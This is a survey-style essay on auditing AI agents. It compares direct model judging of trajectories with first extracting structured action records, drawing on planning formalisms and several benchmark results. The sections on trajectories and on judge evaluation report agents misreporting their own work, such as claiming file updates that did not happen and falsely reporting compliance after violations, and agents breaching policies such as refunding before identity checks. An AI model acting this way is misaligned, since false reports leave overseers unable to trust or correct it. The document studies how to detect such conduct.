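# Extracting structured action records before judging whether an AI agent broke a norm

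## What is proposed, and what is it meant to fix?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step, often with no person watching. Agents now manage email, book travel, move money and edit code. Each run produces a trajectory, an ordered log of the agent's instructions, its reasoning where the system recorded it, its actions, and what the environment returned. A compliance officer, safety team or outside auditor may later want to use that log to determine whether the agent broke a rule. They can't tell from the task's outcome alone, because an agent can complete its task and still do something forbidden along the way.

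The proposal is to turn an AI agent's trajectory into action records before judging whether the agent broke a norm. Action records are structured entries that state who did what to what, when, under which preconditions and with which effects. In direct judging, an overseer gives the unprocessed trajectory and the rules to a language model, called a model judge, and asks for a verdict. In extract-then-judge, an extractor (a program or another model) first produces the records. The verdict is then based on the records and comes from either a model judge or a rule checker, which is a program that applies formal rules to the records without a model's judgement. The hope is that verdicts on short, explicit entries will be more accurate and easier to check than verdicts on raw logs.

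### Norms and violations

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits conduct under stated conditions. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) represents each norm as a modality (obligation or prohibition), a condition and an action. In its example, robots serve the offices of a building, and no robot may move into an office that another occupies. The robots may do anything that no norm forbids. An agent violates an obligation by failing to perform the required action, and a prohibition by performing the forbidden one.

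Most real rules have more parts than this. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti, 2021) gives the example of a Milan traffic rule that requires anyone who drives into the restricted zone between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. to pay 6 euros within 24 hours. Entering the zone triggers the obligation, and the time of entry sets the deadline. The driver fulfils the obligation by paying before the deadline and violates it otherwise. For a prohibition, the outcomes are reversed. If Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its release, lending it during that period violates the norm, and not lending it for the full two years fulfils the norm.

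Exceptions can apply at different points in a norm. Ambulances don't have to pay to drive into the Milan zone, so for them the obligation never arises. Schoolteachers may borrow any DVD, so the prohibition stands but their loans do not breach it. A person with a positive Covid-19 test must stay at home for fifteen days, unless the house is on fire. This last example, also from Fornara and colleagues, is difficult to handle with records because the fire is neither the trigger nor the regulated act. Accurate records of the test and the departure would support the wrong verdict if they left out the fire.

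Whether an action breaks a norm can also depend on the task under way. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a ban on passing through London that applies only during a journey, so an agent's presence in London may or may not be a breach. Timing matters too, because nobody can violate a norm that was not in force at the time. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (Akinkunmi and Babalola, 2018) therefore gives every norm an identity and a period of validity. Its example is a seller who must supply an order within 48 hours of acknowledged payment.

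Some rules can't be judged either satisfied or violated when the log ends. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) considers the rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing sequences of events, the rule is written □(invoice → ◇paid), where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". A log that stops before payment does not violate this formula, because payment could still come. Alamdari and colleagues therefore add a third verdict for rules that are still undecided. Fornara and colleagues likewise say that no agent can violate an obligation that has no deadline.

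Finally, a norm may apply to a whole run rather than to any single step. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) imagine a purchasing agent that may spend at most $100 per purchase without approval and at most $250 a day. If it makes three $90 purchases in one day, each is within the per-purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. Checking each purchase on its own cannot reveal this violation, however accurate the check is.

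### From symbolic events to plain text

Much of this anatomy comes from research on normative multi-agent systems, which studies societies of software agents under explicit norms. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) reviews the field's monitors. Some were rule engines, which fire an if-then rule whenever the facts in memory match its conditions. *Normative monitoring* (Alvarez-Napagao, Aldewereld and colleagues, 2011) used this approach, as did later work by Fornara and colleagues. Other monitors used the event calculus, a logic that derives which facts hold at a given time from the events that started or ended them, or model checking, which tests a temporal-logic formula against sequences of states. In all of these, the behaviour and the norm were already expressed in symbols, and a program decided whether the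 norm had been broken.

In a parallel line of work on business processes, LTL seems to be the most popular language for compliance rules, according to the review *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), though researchers still argue over whether it suits them. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) questions whether temporal logic can represent obligations and prohibitions in a conceptually sound way. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the argument defeats only one crude translation, in which "obligatory" becomes "always true" and "permitted" becomes "eventually true". The dispute matters for any design with a rule checker, because a formal rule that misstates the norm can produce a wrong verdict even from perfect records.

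The older monitors also needed someone to supply the symbols. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, call this reasoning brittle. It often assumes that agents already have the norms, which is unrealistic where norms change, and many norms are too nuanced to formalise easily. Language models offered a way round the problem. He et al. gave three of them short stories about a family at home and ten household norms in ordinary English, such as that children should not enter crawl spaces. For each norm, the model had to answer whether someone had violated it, with "cannot be determined" as a third option. But the stories were much tidier than a real log. A grammar had generated them, with 6 to 30 events in each and mostly one event per sentence, so much of an extractor's work was already done.

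Savarimuthu and colleagues also point to methods for converting textual observations into logic, as a way to fit language models into older agent software. The present proposal uses the same conversion for auditing. A language model handles the messy text, as in the experiment by He and colleagues, and the verdict is based on explicit events, as in the older monitors.

### Where the two designs differ

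Researchers already use direct judging. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulates agents that compete as marketers, chatbot services and fishing businesses. To identify which agents broke the norms of their trade, it gives a small model, GPT-5 mini, the norms in plain language and an agent's actions from the last three rounds. The model returns 0 for no violation, 0.5 for uncertain or 1 for a clear violation, with a short justification. Neither the actions nor the norms go through extraction first.

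*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest current form of extract-then-judge. A writer model reads each trajectory once and produces a ledger, a factual record that it is instructed to keep free of judgements. A reader model later receives the ledger and one policy, still in natural language, and gives a verdict without access to the trajectory. One version of the ledger has seven fixed sections, including a chronological list of the actions that changed something, with their targets, parameters and results. The other version is a detailed prose narrative, which is structured only in a loose sense.

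Alamdari and colleagues go further by putting both the behaviour and the norm in structured form. In their system, TRAC, a language model decides at each step which items on a fixed list of propositions are true ("payment confirmed", "product shipped"). A program then evaluates the norm, written as an LTL formula, against these labels and returns the verdict. The judge can be chosen separately from the input. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), for example, the compliance auditor can be either a set of deterministic checks over logs or a language model that interprets them.

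| Source | Form of the behaviour | Form of the norm | Verdict from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Steinhardt | raw actions | plain language | model judge |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | ledger by a model | plain language | model judge |
| Alamdari and colleagues | propositions labelled by a model | LTL formula | rule checker |
| Fornara and colleagues | events entered as symbolic data | if-then rules | rule checker |

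The extractor can be a model or a script. Nagarajan and colleagues also test a script that lists every tool call in order and uses fixed rules to pick out email addresses, amounts and file paths. Extractors also differ in whether they are given the norm. TRAC's labeller looks for the propositions that the rules mention, which keeps the records short but ties them to those rules. The ledger writer receives no policy, so its ledger can be used with rules written later, but it must predict which facts those rules will depend on.

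### Why a trajectory is hard to judge

The most obvious difficulty is the length of agent logs. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) observes that agents now run for hours or even days, and the text they leave is long, free-form and often messy. The coding runs collected in *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) average about 120 steps. *TRAIL* (2025) cites the weakness of model judges on long inputs as one reason few people had yet used them on agent logs.

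Within that length, the evidence for judging one step can be scattered over distant instructions and observations, as Qi and colleagues point out. For instance, a late decision may conflict with a constraint from the opening message. They study errors that make a task fail rather than norm violations, but the search problem is similar. Kurady and colleagues give an example from insurance, where an account with more than 250,000 dollars of losses in five years must go to a manager. The first document shows 210,000 dollars, so the account correctly passes the check. A later document adds a claim of 75,000 dollars, but the workflow does not repeat the check. To find the breach, a judge has to add figures from two different steps and compare the sum with a rule that the workflow applied between them.

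A trajectory also mixes events with the agent's own account of them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) separates the plan that a coding agent states, the report it writes at the end, and the log of tool calls, which is recorded by the surrounding software rather than the agent. The report is a poor substitute for the log because, in that paper's data, it referred to only about one action in eleven. Reports can also be false. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), misrepresentation of the agent's own actions accounts for about a tenth of user-reported failures, including an agent that reported updating 15 files when one of them had not changed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that even when the task succeeds, the report may misdescribe what the agent observed or produced. An accurate log may still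 not show whether an action took effect. In one set-up of *Claim Laundering* (2026), an agent's clicks on a shopping site stay in the record although the page shows the options unselected. This matters because a norm may depend on either the attempt or its effect.

The number of norms is another problem. An organisation may have dozens, and may add more after the run, when an incident prompts a new rule. With direct judging, each new rule requires another pass over every stored trajectory. Putting many rules into one request reduces the number of passes but gives the judge more rules to keep apart, and Alamdari and colleagues find that models get worse at reasoning about sequences of events as the number of constraints grows.

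### The case for extraction and the case against it

Extracting records first gives the judge less to search, because a record leaves out most of what has no bearing on conduct. In one of the benchmarks that Nagarajan and colleagues use, a check reads about 2,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process) from a ledger, against about 30,000 from the trajectory. Consistency should improve as well, because every norm is applied to the same version of the facts, and a rule checker always returns the same verdict for the same records and rules. For an auditor, the most important benefit would be evidence that can be checked. If each record carries a source link, a pointer to the passage of the trajectory that supports it, a person can test a finding of violation entry by entry, and can tell a mistake about what happened from a mistake about what the norm requires. A judge that gives a direct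 verdict may also justify it, but it can write a plausible justification without having found the deciding passage.

However, a judge who receives only the records cannot recover what the extractor left out, and the same omission affects every later check. Nagarajan and colleagues report trouble capturing even basic details, including what a message said and who took an action when the user and agent could both act. The extractor is often a language model, which can introduce its own errors. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to match agents' claims to the log, it credited the agents far more often than human readers did. Kurady and colleagues describe workflows in which the case drifts away from the original submission even though every hand-off correctly summarises what it received. Extraction also does not always save work, because writing a ledger for a single check takes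 more tokens than rereading the trajectory once, and a rule checker needs someone to formalise the norms. A simpler alternative may capture part of the benefit by having a model judge list the relevant actions before deciding, with the whole trajectory still available. Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the raw trajectories and have a person review them before any decision with serious consequences.

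## How is behaviour turned into action records?

Action records take their basic form from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. A planner needs to know what must be true before an action can happen and what the action would make true or false. An auditor needs the same facts about actions that have already happened.

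### Actions as changes of state

The standard format comes from a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, represent the world as a set of logical statements, such as "the box is at place b". They describe each action by its name, parameters, preconditions and effects. The effects are split into an add list of statements that the action makes true and a delete list of statements that it makes false or leaves in doubt.

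Brachman and Levesque (2005) give the example of a robot that pushes an object through a door from room 1 to room 2:

- **Preconditions:** the robot is in room 1, the object is in room 1, and the door connects the two rooms.
- **Delete list:** the robot is in room 1; the object is in room 1.
- **Add list:** the robot is in room 2; the object is in room 2.

If S is the old state and a is an action whose preconditions hold in S, the new state S′ is

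S′ = (S − Delete(a)) ∪ Add(a)

Applying an action removes everything on its delete list and then adds everything on its add list. The statement that the door connects the rooms is on neither list, so it carries over. An earlier planner needed a separate axiom for every relation that an action left unchanged, such as the axiom that boxes stay put when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes avoid this by assuming that an action changes only what its description mentions.

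This assumption keeps records short, but an incomplete delete list can leave outdated facts in the auditor's reconstructed state. Suppose a customer's identity check lapses when the session ends. If the delete list for "end session" omits "identity verified", the reconstructed state will show a verified customer for the rest of the log. Facts that depend on other facts need similar care. In STRIPS, the statement that two boxes are next to each other carries a list of the positions it was derived from, and the program checks that those positions still hold before using the statement. An auditor could treat "eligible for a refund" in the same way.

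Most later planners use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), introduced in 1998, which separates general descriptions of action types from the facts of a particular problem. For an audit, someone would describe the agent's tools once, and only the starting facts would change from run to run.

Replaying actions in this way can also expose an extractor's mistakes. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) applies PDDL to stories that test whether a language model can track what the characters believe. A parser proposes events from the story, and a program checks each event's preconditions before applying its effects. The program rejects impossible events, so these errors don't spread to later states. Only the behaviour is structured, and a model answers the final question. The method needs the action types to be described in advance. The model was unreliable when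 it also had to work out what each action requires and changes.

### Possible actions and permitted actions

In planning, a precondition is whatever an action needs in order to work. A refund tool needs an existing order and a payment that hasn't already been refunded. A company may also require the agent to verify the customer's identity, but the tool might work without that. The order and payment requirements are physical conditions (or, for software, technical ones), while the identity check is a normative condition.

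*ToolGate* (2026) writes technical conditions as contracts of the form {P} t {Q}. P must hold in a trusted record of the current state before the agent may call tool t, and Q describes what should hold afterwards. But a call that satisfies the tool's own requirements can still break a rule. Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) make this point in *LedgerAgent* about customer-service agents, whose policies often depend on the state of the case. Their system keeps the observed facts in a ledger and checks policy constraints against it before the agent makes a call that changes anything. It therefore blocks violations in advance, while an auditor has to find them afterwards.

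An auditor should keep technical preconditions separate from normative conditions, because a failure means something different in each case. If the log contains a refund whose technical preconditions were false in the reconstructed state, the records are probably wrong. The extractor may have missed an event or recorded a failed call as a success. If only the normative condition was false, the records may be accurate, in which case the agent broke the norm. If a designer listed "identity verified" as a technical precondition, the replay would reject a real refund made without that check as impossible, and the violation would look like an extraction error.

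### Triples and event nodes

Many extractors produce triples, such as (agent, refunded, order 71), because triples join easily into a knowledge graph. But the relation in a triple links only two things, and most events involve more. Noy and Rector (2006), in *Defining N-ary Relations on the Semantic Web*, give the example of John buying the book *Lenny the Lion* from an online shop for $15 as a birthday gift. The purchase has a buyer, a seller, an object, an amount and a purpose.

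One could split it into (John, bought, *Lenny the Lion*) and (John, paid, $15), but this breaks down as soon as John buys a second book, because nothing ties either price to either book. Noy and Rector's remedy is to give the purchase a node of its own and attach each detail to it:

- (Purchase_1, has_buyer, John)
- (Purchase_1, has_seller, books.example.com)
- (Purchase_1, has_object, Lenny_the_Lion)
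- (Purchase_1, has_amount, 15)
- (Purchase_1, has_purpose, Birthday_Gift)

They recommend naming the node wherever two distinct events might have identical details. This matters for any norm that depends on a total across actions, such as a daily spending limit, because an auditor who merged two identical purchases would understate the amount spent.

A set of triples has no order, so a record must represent the order of actions explicitly. For a flight that stops in Los Angeles, Dallas and New York, Noy and Rector create a node for each segment and link it to the next. Records of an agent's actions can use such links, time stamps, or both.

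They also distinguish details of an event from details of a statement about it. For example, the amount of a refund is a detail of the refund, while the source link is a detail of the statement that the refund had that amount, because another detail of the same refund may come from a different passage of the log. Ideally, then, every triple has its own source link.

### From the log to the records

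Extraction starts by splitting the trajectory into steps. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program that makes no model calls. The program treats each tool call and its result as one unit, which is sensible because a call without its result shows only an attempt. It splits the agent's messages into paragraphs. Each unit keeps an identifier, its original text and its position in the log, so it can be traced back to its source. The program then uses explicit cues, such as object identifiers and the links between calls and replies, to group the units into what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported. A model reads this structured record, in which the user's requirements remain in ordinary language, and judges which decisions the user ought to check.

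Next, the extractor has to name each action and fill in its slots. A schema lists the allowed action types, such as "refund" or "identity check", and the slots for each. It also determines which of several true descriptions of an act is recorded. In *Planning Agents on an Ego-Trip*, Bansal, Sistla and colleagues (2025) similarly restrict GPT-4o to a fixed list of entity types and relations when it extracts triples from business software documentation. Without such a list, they warn, extraction can produce a huge number of irrelevant triples. The resulting graph describes tools rather than behaviour. It helps agents find the right tool and involves no norms or verdicts.

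The same entity or relation often appears under several names, which the extractor has to merge. Bansal and colleagues turn "Supplier", "supplier" and "suppliers" into one node, and "works at", "works for" and "employed by" into one relation. In an agent's log, a customer may appear as an account number, an email address and "you". If the extractor doesn't merge these, an identity check may seem to concern someone other than the person who received the refund. Merging different customers by mistake can make a check on one appear to justify a refund to another.

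Logs rarely include all of an action's preconditions and effects, so the extractor or its designer must supply the rest. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses language models to infer preconditions and effects from a tool's name, description, input format and documentation, and from traces that list the known facts before and after a call. The difference between the two lists shows the call's effects. Failed calls could also reveal missing preconditions, although the experiments used mostly successful calls. The system then maps the model's wording to a fixed vocabulary, so that different phrases for an event's identifier become the same variable.

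Models inferred preconditions from documentation more accurately than effects. Averaged over the models, the inferred contracts had an F1 score of 1.00 for preconditions and 0.77 for effects. F1 reaches 1 only when a model finds every correct item and adds no wrong ones. For example, several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one particular event. These gaps mattered when Babu and Iyer used the contracts to choose which tool to offer an agent next. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from documentation alone, the correct tool was on offer in 84 percent of 283 steps, compared with every step when the model also had the traces. This was an easy setting, with 100 synthetic tools and a vocabulary fixed in advance. The contracts also cover only what tools need to work, so an auditor would still have to get the normative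 conditions from the rules themselves.

The final step is to match the records to the norms. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), a program translates the agent's run into Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules. In one example, an agent tries to strip sensitive information from a file, combines the output with other data and sends the result outside. The rules trace sensitivity from file to file, and the basic facts carry probabilities because some are uncertain. Both the behaviour and the policy are structured, and a program produces the verdict.

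The log may not contain all the facts that a norm refers to. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies cases in which the tool results contain none of the attributes that the policy depends on, such as a file's sensitivity or intended audience, so even a perfect extractor could not find them there. The proposed system, Sentinel, takes these facts from a separate graph of the organisation, simulates each tool call on that graph and uses a program to check whether the result would break a rule.

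### Copying from a log and reading prose

The difficulty of extracting a record depends mostly on the form of the evidence. A tool-call log already contains the tool's name, its arguments and its result, so a script can copy them into slots without interpreting any language. The record can still be wrong about what the entries mean. In one of Sun and colleagues' case studies, a coding agent's tests of an outside service passed because they reused a stored response, and no live request reached the service. A script would accurately copy "test passed", but adding the effect "the connection works" would be a mistake.

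Prose requires much more interpretation. *Automated Action Model Acquisition from Narrative Texts* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents NaRuto, a system that derives PDDL-style action descriptions from stories. It finds each verb, labels who did what to whom, and replaces pronouns and other later mentions of a person or thing with the name first used for it. It must also work out which verbs describe things that happened. In "Bryan tries to hit Jack", the hitting may never occur, so NaRuto treats "try to hit" as a single action. In "She will hate me if I tell the truth", it separates the condition from the consequence. An earlier, partly manual system called StoryFramer extracted only "intended" from a sentence in which a sheriff intended to shoot a man. An extractor that kept only "shoot" would be even worse for an auditor, because it would record an intention as an act.

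NaRuto uses a language model trained on collections of everyday knowledge to predict unstated preconditions and effects. For example, it predicts that Bryan must be close to Jack to hit him. Other models then remove predictions that repeat or contradict more probable ones.

Li and colleagues asked planning experts to rate descriptions of the actions in two short stories from 1 to 5. For a story set in the Old American West, the better version of NaRuto averaged 3.57, against 3.26 for StoryFramer and 4.34 for a description written by hand. For a story about Aladdin, it scored 3.34 and StoryFramer scored 4.04. The experts rated preconditions higher than effects in all the generated descriptions, which fits Babu and Iyer's finding that effects are harder to infer from documentation. NaRuto structures the behaviour in a text but does not judge it against norms. It also produces general descriptions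 of actions such as "shoot", but an auditor needs records of particular acts, with their times and participants.

Before a model can fill any slots from video, it has to recognise the people and objects in the frames, follow them from one frame to the next, and decide where each action begins and ends. There may also be no equivalent of a tool's result to show whether the action succeeded.

### A refund, worked through

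Suppose that a customer-service agent is subject to the norm "no refund over $100 before identity is verified". Its log has four steps:

1. At 10:02:05, the agent looks up order 71. The result shows that customer 9 paid $180.
2. At 10:02:40, it refunds $180 on order 71. The tool reports success.
3. At 10:03:15, it checks the identity of customer 9. The customer passes.
4. At 10:03:50, it writes to the customer: "I verified you and issued your refund."

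An extractor that ignores time might produce these triples:

| Subject | Relation | Object | Source link |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_1 | type | order lookup | step 1 |
| lookup_1 | order | order_71 | step 1 |
| order_71 | placed_by | customer_9 | step 1 |
| refund_1 | type | refund | step 2 |
| refund_1 | order | order_71 | step 2 |
| refund_1 | amount | $180 | step 2 |
| check_1 | type | identity check | step 3 |
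| check_1 | customer | customer_9 | step 3 |
| check_1 | result | passed | step 3 |
| message_1 | type | message to customer | step 4 |
| message_1 | claims | check_1 | step 4 |
| message_1 | claims | refund_1 | step 4 |

Every triple is true, but together they suggest that the agent complied. There is a refund over $100, and there is a successful identity check on the same customer. The agent's message strengthens this impression because it mentions the verification first. Two more triples change the verdict:

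- (refund_1, time, 10:02:40)
- (check_1, time, 10:03:15)

A rule checker can now apply the norm as it was meant. It looks for a refund over $100 with no earlier successful identity check on the same customer. Refund_1 matches, so the agent violated the norm. In this example, both the behaviour and the norm are in structured form, and a program gives the verdict.

Replaying the state gives the same answer:

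| Step | Deletes | Adds | Is customer 9 verified afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order 71 | nothing | nothing | no |
| Refund $180 | payment held for order 71 | order 71 refunded | no |
| Check identity | nothing | customer 9 verified | yes |

The refund meets its technical precondition, because the company still has the $180, but not its normative condition, because "customer 9 verified" is not in the state when the agent issues the refund. The later check doesn't change this, since the norm concerns the moment of the refund. An auditor who looked only at the final state would find both "order 71 refunded" and "customer 9 verified", and would make the same mistake as with the untimed triples.

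The message is evidence of what the agent told the customer, so it should be recorded as a claim and not as a second identity check. Sun and colleagues distinguish claimed from actual verification in the instructions for grading their monitors, just as they distinguish attempted from successful actions.

The verdict still assumes that the log covers every relevant conversation and that its time stamps mark the right moments. If the agent had verified the customer in an earlier conversation that the log does not cover, there would be no violation. When calls overlap, the auditor should compare the time the verification result arrived with the time the refund started, because the verification counts only once its result arrives.

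### Norms and states as graphs

The refund norm is simple enough to write as one query. For norms with deadlines and exceptions, *Graphical norms via conceptual graphs* (Croitoru, Oren and colleagues, 2012) draws both the norms and the facts as diagrams. It divides a norm into its type, the condition that activates it, the condition it imposes, the condition that ends it, and the agents it applies to. In the paper's example, a repair shop must repair each car within seven days of its arrival.

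In a conceptual graph, boxes represent things and ovals represent relations between them. An oval can connect any number of boxes, so a single "arrives" relation can join a shop, a vehicle and a time without the extra node that triples require. The norm's graph contains general boxes, such as "any repair shop", "any vehicle" and "any time". When car c1 arrives at Bob's shop on day 12, a program tries to map the norm's graph onto the graph of this fact. The mapping, called a projection, must preserve the connections but may replace a general label with a more specific one. Here "any vehicle" maps to car c1, "any repair shop" to Bob's and "any time" to day 12. The projection succeeds, so the program creates an obligation for Bob to repair c1 by day 19. A projection exists exactly when the facts and the hierarchy of labels logically imply the norm's pattern, so finding one proves that the pattern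 holds.

Croitoru and colleagues treat permissions as exceptions. A power failure allows the shop seven extra days, so on day 20 the program must check for an applicable permission before it reports a violation. The program also assumes that anything absent from the facts is false. If there is no record that Bob has repaired the car, it concludes that he hasn't. This works when the records are complete, but one missed record of a repair can create a false violation. The behaviour and the norm are both in structured form, and a program derives the verdict. The facts are supplied as symbols, so the work does not test extraction.

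A graph can also represent a state that changes with every action. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check plans that language models write for household robots. The nodes are the robot, the rooms and the objects. Edges show relations such as "near", "inside" and "holding", and labels show whether an object is open, cooked or washed. To grasp a cup in a cupboard, the robot must be near the cup and have a free gripper, and the cupboard must be open. A program applies the planned actions to the graph one at a time and stops at the first action whose preconditions are not met.

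A separate check covers the plan as a whole. The robot must close every container it opens and switch off any appliance that would be dangerous to leave on. These requirements are close to norms because the robot is physically able to break them, for example by walking away from an open fridge. The plan and the safety rules are both in structured form, and a program decides whether the plan follows the rules. The program also repairs what it can and returns only the remaining problems to the language model. For example, if a grasp fails because the robot is too far away, the program inserts a step that moves the robot closer.

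On 100 long household tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B succeeded 41.2 percent of the time alone and 91.8 percent with GAVEL. It succeeded 76.4 percent of the time when GAVEL returned every error to the model and made no automatic repairs. On 100 instructions that each combined several tasks, GAVEL also raised the success rates of larger models, from 24.6 to 99.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 38.6 to 99.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures measure how often the final plan worked, so they are only indirect evidence about verdicts, but they suggest that a program with explicit preconditions catches many errors that strong models still make.

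An auditor would have to adapt the method. The program can stop at an impossible step because nothing has happened yet, whereas an auditor has to mark the discrepancy and continue through the rest of the log. GAVEL also starts from plans already written in nine fixed action types, so most of the extraction is already done. Even so, when Wang and colleagues examined 38 instructions on which Qwen3-8B with GAVEL still failed, they traced 21 of the failures to extracting objects from the written instruction and only five to plans that the robot could not execute.

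## How well do models judge the raw trajectory?

Extracting action records is worthwhile only if it leads to better verdicts than judging the raw trajectory. A model judging the raw trajectory can misread what happened, or it can identify the events correctly and still misapply the norm. Better records could prevent the first error but not the second.

### Household stories

In an early test of direct judging, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, Mixtral and Llama 2 each judge 80 household stories against ten norms, for a total of 800 verdicts per model. Three people annotated each story, and their majority answer served as the reference. GPT-4 matched it 86 percent of the time, Mixtral 81 percent and Llama 2 58 percent. But GPT-4 missed 51 percent of the violations the annotators found.

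The accuracy figure doesn't show this because "no violation" was usually the right answer, and GPT-4 wrongly reported a violation in only 4 percent of compliant cases. Together, these figures imply that violations made up about a fifth of the cases. In 100 cases with 21 violations, GPT-4 would catch about 10, miss 11 and raise 3 false alarms, for a total of 86 correct answers. A judge that never reported a violation would still get 79 right. Its accuracy would rise as violations became rarer, reaching 99 percent if one run in a hundred broke a rule. An overseer therefore needs to know the share of violations the judge flags (its recall) and the share of compliant cases it flags (its false-alarm rate).

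Some of GPT-4's misses may have been answers of "cannot be determined". GPT-4 gave that answer in many cases, and He and colleagues counted it as "no" for every model because the annotators never chose it. The difference matters to an auditor, because "cannot be determined" is a reason to look again.

On average, the three models judged prohibitions correctly 82 percent of the time and obligations 68 percent of the time. He et al. suggest that prohibitions may be more common in the text the models learned from. Obligations may also be harder to judge because breaking one often means that something didn't happen in the story, whereas breaking a prohibition is usually an event. Accuracy also varied by norm. GPT-4 was right every time about entering an occupied bathroom, but only 62.5 percent of the time about keeping fruit and vegetables in the refrigerator.

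These errors suggest that structured input alone may not be enough for extract-then-judge to produce good verdicts. The stories were already close to structured form, but the norms were in plain English and the models themselves gave the verdicts.

The story text was also incomplete. He and colleagues had to tell the models that the whole family starts in the living room, that nobody else is in the house, and that any event the story doesn't mention did not happen. They supplied no floor plan, and Llama 2 sometimes assumed that rooms such as the kitchen had crawl spaces. A set of action records would need similar additions, such as a starting state and a statement of whether the log is complete.

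Later models score much higher on short stories. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 stories about everyday norms, such as knocking before entering and waiting one's turn in a queue. The models answered eight questions about each story, including what the norm was and whether someone had broken it. They averaged 95 percent, and GPT-4o reached almost 99 percent. These scores are not comparable with the 86 percent from 2024, because each story had only about 100 words and one norm, and the scores combine questions about violations with easier ones.

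Chowdhury and colleagues also turned the stories into comic strips, on which the models averaged 84 percent. Each model first wrote out the story it saw and then answered from that account, a loose form of extraction. Part of the drop probably came from models misreading the pictures, although a few strips could support a different story from the one intended. In both formats, the models did worst on stories in which someone punishes bystanders for failing to punish a violator. Median accuracy on these was 75 percent, compared with 96 percent for ordinary violations.

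### Detecting a fault or flagging everything

An agent's log is harder to label than a short story. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, human reviewers of 600 runs changed 32 of the labels carried over from the original test cases. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoids this problem by inserting the violations deliberately. A script handles refund requests correctly at a simulated support desk by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the refund policy, confirming eligibility, refunding the exact amount and replying. A program then inserts a single fault into a correct run and replays it. This produces 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, and each faulty run has a "clean parent", the same run without the fault.

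The six types of fault are skipping the eligibility check, refunding the wrong amount, looking up the order again instead of reading the policy, requesting the policy for an invented product, stopping early, and adding an invented promise to the reply. Only the last two change the reply the customer sees.

Mohammadi first had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judge each run from the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged 74 percent of the runs in which the agent had skipped the eligibility check, but it could not have detected the omission, because the reply was identical to the one in the clean parent run. It flagged certain replies whether or not the agent had followed the procedure.

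To expose this, Mohammadi computes paired discrimination. If J(x) is 1 when the judge flags run x and 0 when it does not, then over n pairs

Δ = (1/n) Σ [J(faulty run) − J(its clean parent)]

A judge scores +1 if it flags every faulty run and no clean parent, and 0 if it flags both equally often. For the skipped eligibility checks, the reply-only judge scored exactly 0 despite its 74 percent recall.

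| Judge | What it read | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, judging the reply | request and reply | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| 14B model, checking each step | whole trajectory | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| 8B model, checking each step | whole trajectory | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Program with eight rules | whole trajectory | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |

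The last column covers only the 251 faulty runs whose parents were in the judged set, and some parents count several times, so it is not simply the difference between the two columns before it. Reporting recall alone would be misleading for the 8B model, which caught nearly every fault by flagging 397 of the 400 runs.

The same 14B model did much better when it was given the whole trajectory and told to check each step against the procedure. It flagged every fault that left the reply unchanged, and none of the clean runs. Mohammadi then separated the effect of the instruction from that of the extra information. The model's paired discrimination on those hidden faults was +0.69 when it saw every step but had to judge only the reply, and +1.00 when it was told to check each step. The difference came from the subtler faults. Without the instruction, the model still caught every refund that was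 wrong or unchecked, but only 6 of 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order instead of the policy.

A fair baseline for extraction is a carefully instructed judge that reads the raw trajectory. Writing action records forces a model to go through the steps one by one, and a better prompt can bring some of that benefit without any records. Comparing extraction with a loosely instructed judge would therefore overstate how much the records help.

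The model often failed to check the agent's reply even when it checked the steps. It caught one invented promise, a voucher offered as an apology, all 8 times, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one case, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription, but no subscription appeared in the log. The judge went through all six steps and still passed the run. Action records might help because a judge or program could look for the action that should support each recorded claim.

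Some agents also deny their violations in their final reports. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance after 12 of 20 violations. Other models did so less often, and Qwen 3.8 27B made no such claim in 10 runs.

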